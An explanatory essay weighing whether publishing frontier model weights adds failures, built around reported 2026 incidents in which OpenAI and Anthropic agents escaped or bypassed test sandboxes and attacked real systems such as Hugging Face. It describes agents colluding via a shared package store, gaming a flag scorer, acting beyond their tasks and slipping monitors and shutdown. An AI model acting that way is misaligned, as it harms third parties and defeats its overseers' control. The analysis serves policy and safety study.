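# Whether publishing frontier AI model weights multiplies failures, given that controlled systems already fail

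## What changes when model weights are published

A large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. A computer answers a question by putting it through a long calculation with these numbers, so anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and change it. The file costs very little to copy, even though *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

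A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and people use the model through a chat application or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT work this way. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. As a middle option, some developers let customers fine-tune a model they can't download. (Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour and costs far less than the original training.) The argument over publication is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Closed models have held the lead there, which Bengio and colleagues estimated at less than a year.

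Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", although a typical release omits the training data and training code. With open-source software, programmers can read the code, find faulty lines and rewrite them, and the licence lets them change and share it. Model weights have no readable lines, so nobody can find the one that makes a model ignore an instruction. People learn what the model does chiefly by running it and experimenting on its internals. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay of Stanford University calls such releases "open distribution". Licences also do little to control how models are used in practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which users allegedly turned to Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

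An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. When an agent goes wrong, it can delete files or log in to somebody else's computer, not just produce bad text as a chatbot would. Developers therefore often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, for instance by blocking its access to the internet. But an agent whose job is to act on the open web needs internet access, so it cannot be fully sealed off.

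In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models. Opponents of publishing weights argue that if a carefully controlled system can fail like this, publishing the weights of such models would cause more failures and remove the means of stopping them. Supporters reply that failures inside closed companies stay hidden, and that open weights let more people find and fix them. Others think neither argument settles the question for all models, and that developers should test each model and decide from the results.

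### What happens to each protection

The developer of a closed model can combine several safeguards. Refusals are a model-level safeguard, trained into the weights. The others are system-level safeguards, which operate outside the model through machines and accounts that the developer controls. Published weights therefore include the trained refusals but not the system-level safeguards.

| Protection | After publication | Can a new operator rebuild it? | Can anyone require that? |
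|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Travel with the weights; cheap fine-tuning removes them | Yes, by further training | Licences try to; EU law may reach someone who changes the model substantially |
| Filters on requests and answers | Gone, or shipped alongside and easy to switch off | Yes | A hosting company can, of its own customers |
| Usage monitoring | The developer sees nothing | Only for the operator's own copy | A hosting company can, of its own customers |
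| Account bans | Gone | Only for the operator's own users | Hardly; a banned user can run a private copy |
| Sandbox | Was never part of the weights | Yes, with skill and effort | Only through rules on particular uses |
| Shutdown | Passes to each operator | Yes, for the operator's own copy | Anyone with legal power over that operator |
| Recall | Gone | No | Regulators can order the developer to act, but the developer cannot retrieve copies |

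A model trained to refuse requests for help with a weapon will still refuse them after its weights are published, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to prevent this. Current safety training fails within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, a step being one small adjustment of the weights. Methods built to resist tampering have lasted several hundred steps at most when outside teams attacked them. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to break. Thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled already exist. Thinking Machines, which publishes model weights itself, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it does not count refusals as a durable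 safeguard for an open release. Before releasing its Inkling models, the company fine-tuned versions that comply with harmful requests, to see what they could do.

Closed models have a similar weakness. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts worded to trick the model) and sometimes through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. But the developer of a closed model can notice and respond.

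Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts better than adding defences after training, because fine-tuning then has no suppressed knowledge to bring back. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added later. However, an operator can still give the model a textbook on the missing subject. Skills like hacking, which an agent needs to get out of a sandbox, also overlap so heavily with ordinary programming and defensive security that it is unclear whether filtering can work for them at all.

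Filters are separate programs that screen a request before the model receives it and an answer before the user does. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but an operator who does not want it can leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute still considers filters worth shipping because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated abusers and give honest companies something to build on. Advocates of openness also concede the loss of protection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) calls the complaint about missing guardrails "a fair critique", but objects that the guardrails on closed models also hinder people repairing security holes.

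With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can look for patterns across customers, check who those customers are and ban accounts based on the behaviour it sees. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after publication, these jobs move to the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them for others. A cloud company hosting an open model can keep logs and close accounts much as OpenAI can, but nobody can monitor all the copies together. If the same agent misbehaves in the same way on fifty private machines, there may be fifty logs or none, and nobody is in a position to compare them.

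The sandbox is a different case, which discussions of open weights tend to overlook. Publication omits the sandbox rather than damaging it, so every operator who runs an agent has to build one. Operators will range from security laboratories with isolated networks to hobbyists who give an agent unrestricted access to a laptop.

Once a model's weights are published, its developer can no longer recall it, meaning withdraw it so that no one can go on running it. Any operator can still shut down a copy it controls, if it notices a problem in time. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month, had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better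 version and asked people to switch. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which stops casual users and slows its spread, but anyone who already has the file can keep running it.

Model size offers some protection for now. The strongest open-weight models of summer 2026, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, have more than two trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up over two terabytes, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so far fewer people can run such a model at full size than can download it.

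The law can compel some of this rebuilding. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for sharing data under controls, describes the EU's rules. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, open and closed alike, and to evaluate their models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Open-source exemptions do not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Running an unaltered copy in a poor sandbox does not make an operator a provider, though separate rules may apply to the use, for instance if an employer has the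 model rank job applicants. China's main rules apply to services offered to the public there. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unsettled who is responsible for harm done with a modified model.

### Failures, failure modes and harm

"More failures" can mean three different things. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can go wrong, and a failure is one occurrence of it. An agent that works around a network restriction because the restriction blocks its task shows a failure mode; if it happens on Monday and again on Thursday, that makes two failures and still one mode. Severity is how much harm each occurrence does. For a given period these combine as

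expected harm = Σ (number of runs × chance of the failure per run × average harm per failure),

with the sum taken over all failure modes.

If a failure mode occurs once in 100,000 runs, a million runs produce about ten failures and ten million produce about a hundred, with no change in the model. Publishing the weights can increase the number of runs, and it can raise the chance of failure per run if new operators build worse sandboxes than the developer did. But runs of the published model may replace runs of another model with the same fault, in which case the total number of failures does not grow.

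New failure modes require someone to alter the model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss the damage. Many people also handle open models, and any of them can insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

How much harm a failure does depends largely on how soon somebody stops it. An intrusion that an operator halts within the hour does less harm than the same intrusion running for a month on a machine nobody watches. When many products are built on the same published model, a flaw in it can also affect them all at once, and a fix reaches each product only when its operator chooses to install it.

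Misuse, in which a person gets a model to do harm that the person intends, differs from cases in which an agent acts against its own operator's intent. Bengio and colleagues classify these separately, as malicious use and malfunctions. Refusals, filters and bans mainly guard against misuse, where the operator may be the person who wants them removed. The main defences against a straying agent are the sandbox, monitoring and the off switch, which an ordinary operator has every reason to keep working. Publication therefore removes most of the defences against misuse, while the defences against straying agents come to depend on the skill and care of whoever runs the copy. That person can still be reckless, or remove a model's safeguards on purpose and then lose control of it.

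Most research on open-weight risk concerns tampering and misuse, but the July 2026 break-in was a loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. They may be right, but with so little research, that evidence could be missing even if open release does make it worse. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, also publishes open-weight models.

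### The debate before July 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the study. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments and considered whether the government should restrict the release of weights, monitor the field while building the capacity to respond, or accept or promote openness. It recommended monitoring. NTIA judged that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, so the government should leave weights unrestricted for the time being and keep the option of restricting some future classes of model.

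NTIA judged releases by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. It worried that a ban would cut off the research needed to measure that risk. NTIA also considered agents that escape control, since its definition of a dual-use model, taken from Biden's order, included models that could evade human oversight through deception. It gave the government an interval to monitor, the "policymaking runway", which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. Restrictions work best during that interval, because afterwards the capability may be impossible to withdraw.

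President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the preference for openness remained. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treated open-weight models as strategic assets, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a nominally voluntary review of the most capable models before release while ruling out mandatory licensing. In 2024, the NTIA itself pointed out a weakness in its approach: without better research and monitoring, the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous capability.

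## What the 2026 sandbox escapes showed

The July 2026 break-in started with a safety test. Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack, so it knows which safeguards the product will need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag, to prove the attack worked.

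OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters it uses on its commercial products, and with models whose refusals it had weakened, because a model that refuses to hack would score badly whatever its abilities. That left the sandbox as the main protection. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with the safeguards on. The other, a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to keep going on long tasks and to work with other agents.

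The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. But agents that write and run code often need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages, and the agents got out through it.

### The break-in

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the start of the incident to 8 July, when agents reached the open internet. Two days later an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process its datasets, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. In a statement that the interviewer reads out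 in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Hugging Face says it found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, used an open-weight model for part of the analysis, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in Artifactory, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. The same day, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had replaced after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its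 part on 21 July and soon shut the research model down.

The count of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems independently of their developers, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another inside Artifactory, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on this message board once the attack had gathered pace, more than 90% joined quickly. A few refused, but many joined even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

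It is hard to say whether this was one failure or 700. The agents' failures were linked, because each new agent could read what earlier ones had discovered. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that no single agent of similar ability would have reached. So the chance that any one agent would misbehave depended on how many others were running alongside it. Copies on unconnected machines would lack that help unless they found a public website where they could leave notes.

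Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The ExploitGym paper had said that some tasks might be impossible, because it isn't always clear in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. OpenAI had also given some agents a far larger reasoning budget than its customers get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing the sandbox and find the board.

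The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, although OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that they did so for the test's solutions. In their reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they spent days trying to get round that check.

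### The warnings before the attack

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On 12 May an agent in training left a note there asking other agents for a file it lacked, and by 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack and once after it.

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
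| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The people who handled the July compromise did not learn of the board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the research network; responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents' activity had crashed Artifactory the night before; responders found that agents had administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the hole and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
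| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory accounts | Staff began stopping the tests that day |

The June alert is the most damaging item in the table. The responders identified the message board and saw that agents were using Artifactory to get into the network. Agents had gained administrator control the day before, and they kept it for more than a week. Yet when responders found that control on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know about the board. OpenAI removed the agents' shared login, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to JFrog, but within about a day of the restart agents were on the internet again through the same service.

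If OpenAI staff had acted on the warnings in May, they might have changed how the research model behaved as well as closing one escape route. OpenAI trained the model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Training rewarded agents for completing tasks, and in some cases they earned that reward by tampering with the computers around them. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that such probing became more frequent as training went on. This evidence is a correlation within a single run, and OpenAI claims only that the rewards may have contributed.

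OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. In the summary, it concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report uses "could" instead of "should". Almost everything known about the warnings comes from these two documents, because the outside researchers' brief did not cover the agents' behaviour in training or OpenAI's own investigation.

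### Anthropic's incidents

In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also escaped a sandbox, but its testers had instructed it to try. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, the model reached the internet, messaged the researcher in charge and published details online of what it had done. This was good evidence that a frontier model could break out of a sandbox but poor evidence that one would try to without being told, although publishing the details may have gone beyond the instructions.

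After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations without being asked to. The earliest break-in dated from April. Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins before the review, and neither had the two organisations it managed to reach before publishing.

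These models did not have to break out of anything, because the test machines had live internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the instructions told Claude that the machines had no access. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so before the package registry removed it. In the sixth run, a research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

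Six of the 141,006 runs led to break-ins, or about 43 per million. But in these runs testers had told a model to hack something and had removed the safeguards that customers get, so the rate cannot be applied to ordinary use. It may also be too low, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts it had overlooked. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe.

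Anthropic first blamed these incidents more on faulty operations than on its models, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September it largely retracted that explanation. Its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the booby-trapped package, from points partway through its incident, and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers now describe its reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue. They also suspect that the research model stopped partly by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its incident, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

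Anthropic's incidents happened because people left a connection open by mistake and models attacked real systems through it. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, some of them on websites of US federal, state and local government. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, and worked around limits on its web tool. One form went to a police department, and IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes Claude Haiku 4.5 offering information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. But some of the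 cases came from its staff's everyday use of Claude, where nobody had set up a hacking exercise.

### Whether the systems were carefully controlled

The argument against publishing weights often starts from the claim that even a carefully controlled system failed. OpenAI's first announcement supported that claim. In it, OpenAI described a "highly isolated environment" and models that found a previously unknown flaw, and called the incident unprecedented. In its August summary, OpenAI adds that it had tested and validated the sandbox.

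Many security specialists don't accept this. Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype* that the models got out "because someone left the door open". She suspects that OpenAI's account flatters the company, since saying a model was too capable for its sandbox also advertises the model. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argues in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that if safety during a test depends entirely on the test environment, the environment is the weak point.

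Klonick wrote in July, a month before the technical report, and was partly wrong about the facts. She says that OpenAI misconfigured its containment, which describes Anthropic's incidents well, but OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that even Artifactory's maker had not known about. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, goes further in the PBS interview and says that OpenAI deployed the agents with no monitoring. Yet OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July.

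But the technical report also gave the critics better evidence. The unknown flaws are a reasonable excuse for the first compromise of Artifactory but a much weaker one for the second. By 7 July OpenAI knew that agents on the same test had taken over the service through a previously unknown flaw. It fixed that flaw and restarted the tests with Artifactory still in place, despite the risk of another unknown flaw. OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on ExploitGym, where it had removed most of the other safeguards.

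Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that such incidents are preventable. He suggests asking the agent to look for holes in the sandbox before putting it inside, and having a second AI system read what the agent does. OpenAI has since adopted versions of both. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. An alert also helps only if somebody then stops the run, and nobody did on 27 June.

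Anthropic's new system for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour seen in the company's incidents. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

The critics have the better case about July. I would not call a system carefully controlled when its operators let a run continue after tracing an intrusion to it, then restarted the tests two days after finding a full compromise. The sandbox was real, though, and breaking it took skill that few people have.

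If OpenAI was negligent, its failure is weak evidence about what careful control could achieve. Opponents of publication then can't argue that nobody can succeed because a careful company failed. They can still argue that a company with OpenAI's money and expertise skipped precautions on a test it knew to be dangerous, and that ordinary operators are unlikely to be more diligent. If instead control is hard even for those who try, the problem gets worse as models improve, and it affects closed models as well as open ones. That would be a reason to worry about building such agents at all, in addition to any worry about publishing them.

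The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* takes this second view. It predicts that making computer systems secure enough to contain AI reliably will take years, while capabilities advance much faster. This was mostly a forecast in August, but some evidence for it emerged in September.

On 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped its sandbox and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had by then spent two months strengthening its defences, and had paused some training to do so. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades were insufficient. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown system failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. That was far quicker than the eleven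 days in July, and nobody has reported damage like that at Hugging Face. But this escape is harder to blame on a lack of effort by OpenAI.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI moved the work into an offline environment before resuming and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. OpenAI reports that the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks it had tried to isolate. The specialists who built these defences had just been through two escapes, yet the defences still had holes, and it took frontier models to find some of them.

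Other evidence suggests that a well-built sandbox often holds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes an automated search of the company's recent internal tests. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, the search found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. It did find that models had taken advantage of badly configured sandboxes, though without compromising anything outside. The monitors used in the search are imperfect and could have missed an escape.

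The surest and simplest precaution is to give the agent no route to the internet, even through a package store. OpenAI did this for its frontier training only after the second escape. It suits a test, because testers can copy in everything the agent needs beforehand. Operators of agents on the open web have to rely instead on monitoring and the model's own restraint, both of which failed in 2026.

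## The case that publishing weights adds failures

*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, many saw it as a sign of worse attacks to come when open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, called stripping the guardrails from such a model "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, open-weight models would match the July level of the best closed models between November 2026 and February 2027.

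Most of these warnings are about people who would use a published model to attack others. A separate worry is that agents would escape from their own operators, but it is hard to find a named person who derives this worry from the July escape. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, looked for whoever was leading the campaign against open weights and found nobody who admitted to it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter issue *AI #179 Part 2*, says that frontier open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. But he bases the claim on how easily anyone can remove a published model's restrictions, and he discusses the Hugging Face attack separately.

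### The argument in steps

The argument below is therefore reconstructed from a statement Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published in late July, the Center for AI Safety's August newsletter, and a forum post written five months before the attack.

1. A developer with ample money and expertise failed to contain its own agents.
2. Publishing a model's weights lets many more operators run it, most of them with fewer protections than the developer has.
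3. Nobody can watch all of those operators or stop them.
4. Publishing such models therefore leads to more failures.

In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei gives three reasons why open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones: guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is very difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. His concerns include both misuse and models with "serious alignment problems", meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. But he doesn't mention the escape, and he says only that the risk is "potentially" higher and that testing should determine whether it is. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. He opposes such a ban because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

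The Center for AI Safety reported the escapes and the dispute over open weights as separate items in one newsletter. It makes a point close to Amodei's, that a developer can fix jailbreaks in a closed model as people discover them but has very little control over an open model.

The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* comes closest to making the whole argument. It responds to an essay in which Amodei set out defences against dangerous AI without mentioning open models. The post takes those defences in turn and concludes that trained guardrails, output filters and limits on who gets access all stop working once the weights are public. On loss of control, the author argues that however well Anthropic controls Claude, its defences don't apply to the open models that operators around the world will run, many with few or no precautions.

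This argument did not depend on the escape in July, but it added evidence that a frontier agent will attack strangers' computers without anyone asking it to, which in February was still largely a prediction.

The claim that nobody can stop all the operators has the best support. In a comment to the NTIA, the US agency that studied open weights in 2024, OpenAI wrote that it could not have disrupted certain hackers if it had published the weights of the models they were using. The hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. After the July attack, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their systems. Mowshowitz points out that an open-weight model cannot have such a switch, and the bill avoids the problem by covering only models that a company hosts.

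Governments may still be able to stop some operators. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, if governments apply them at the right points. Few people own the hardware that the largest models need, so the companies that rent it out can also refuse customers.

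The claim about many operators is weaker than it looks, because closed models also reach many people. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic connect agents to their own files, inboxes and databases, and build their own sandboxes, well or badly. But their requests pass through the developer's servers, and the developer can cut them off. Publishing a model instead of selling access to it therefore mainly removes the developer's supervision. Publication makes a bigger difference for a model that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory, like the research model that did most of the damage in July. Publishing that model would also have given inexperienced users access to it.

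### Many operators, small chances

Suppose that n operators each run a model for a year, that each has the same chance p of a serious failure in that time, and that one operator's failure has no bearing on another's. Each operator avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The figures in this and later calculations are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for ordinary operators. If five developers each have a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 4.9%. If a thousand operators each have a 0.1% chance, a tenth of each developer's, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Fifty such operators would match the five developers. The argument can therefore hold even if outside operators are more careful than OpenAI, provided there are enough of them.

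However, the formula includes the number of operators but leaves out how many runs each one makes. Suppose instead that every run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, whoever starts it. A developer that makes 1,000 runs then has about a 1% chance of a failure, and a hobbyist who makes 100 runs has about a 0.1% chance. These are the same percentages as before, but now everyone is equally careful. The hobbyists as a group are more likely to produce a failure only because they make 100,000 runs in total, while the developers make 5,000.

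Developers may run a model more than everyone outside the company does. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the July attack. The number of people who download a model is a poor guide to how many failures to expect without data on how much they use it.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because all the operators run the same weights. When a developer releases a model, nobody knows for certain whether it has a particular fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has a fault which gives each operator a 0.2% chance of failure. Each operator's average chance of failure is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one failure drops from 63% to 43%, because half the time the model has no fault and nobody fails. In the extreme case, failure depends entirely on a single flaw in the weights or in popular agent software, so either all the operators fail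 or none do.

| Illustrative case | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 operators, 1% each, independent | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 operators, 0.1% each, independent | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 operators, even chance that the model has a fault, 0.2% each if it does | 43% | 1 |
| 1,000 operators, 0.1% chance of one flaw that makes all of them fail | 0.1% | 1 |

With a thousand operators, the expected number of failures is one per year, however closely the failures are linked. A shared flaw makes a year with any failure less likely but much worse. The people who have to respond could deal with a thousand failures spread over many years, but would be overwhelmed if they all happened in the same week.

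The July failures were also linked because many of OpenAI's research workloads, which were supposed to be separate, used the same login for Artifactory, the package store through which the agents escaped. Operators on unconnected machines would not share a package store. Publishing the weights would remove this kind of link between failures, but it would also spread any fault in the weights to every operator.

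### Layers of protection

Publishing weights can also make each operator more likely to fail, because some of the developer's protections don't come with the weights. If three independent protections each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%). An operator with only one of them fails 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. On these figures, each missing protection multiplies the failure rate by ten.

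A shared flaw undermines this calculation more than the one about operators. Suppose each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, but in 2% of cases a single flaw defeats all three at once. The combined failure rate is then about 2%, or about twenty times the 0.1% rate for independent layers. If the layers always fail together, the combined rate is 10%, the same as for a single layer.

OpenAI's defences had a flaw of this kind. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, and a second agent later did the same independently. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet directly from there, but it then got past them by exploiting Artifactory, the package store that OpenAI allowed through the controls. The protection they gave therefore depended on the security of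 that store. OpenAI now says that every security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls, and that nobody should assume any single one is fully robust.

Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that any one working layer is enough to prevent harm. A monitor isn't enough by itself, because its alert prevents no harm until a person or a program stops the run. If a monitor and a shutdown system each fail 10% of the time, both work 81% of the time, so the pair fails 19% of the time. With a sandbox that also fails 10% of the time, the combined failure rate is 1.9%, rather than the 0.1% that comes from multiplying all three rates.

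Both parts of that pair have to work, and the second failed twice in 2026. Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. The automatic shutdown failed in September, when, as Forkast reported, a model got out through a loophole in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

On these more realistic figures, an operator with only a sandbox fails about five times as often as the developer, not a hundred times. Publishing the weights would still add failures, but the size of the increase matters when weighing those failures against the benefits of a release.

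### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI has published one measurement of how much the instructions and software around a model affect its behaviour. After the July attack, it tested how readily a model breaks into computers outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the hacking test that the escaped agents were taking. It compared models running with the short, generic system prompts it gives research models against models running with the system prompt and harness from its products. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before any request, and a harness is the software that passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions it chooses.

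OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its former level with the set-up from either ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product. It separately tested an "auto-review" feature, in which a second model examines risky commands before they run. The feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

The hundredfold figure needs some caution. OpenAI writes that the tendency "can" fall by this much, which suggests a favourable result more than a typical one, and it designed the test with a known incident in mind. The ratio also doesn't show how many attacks remain. If agents had attacked outside systems in half of the original runs, a hundredfold reduction would lower that to one run in 200, and 20,000 runs would still produce 100 attacks.

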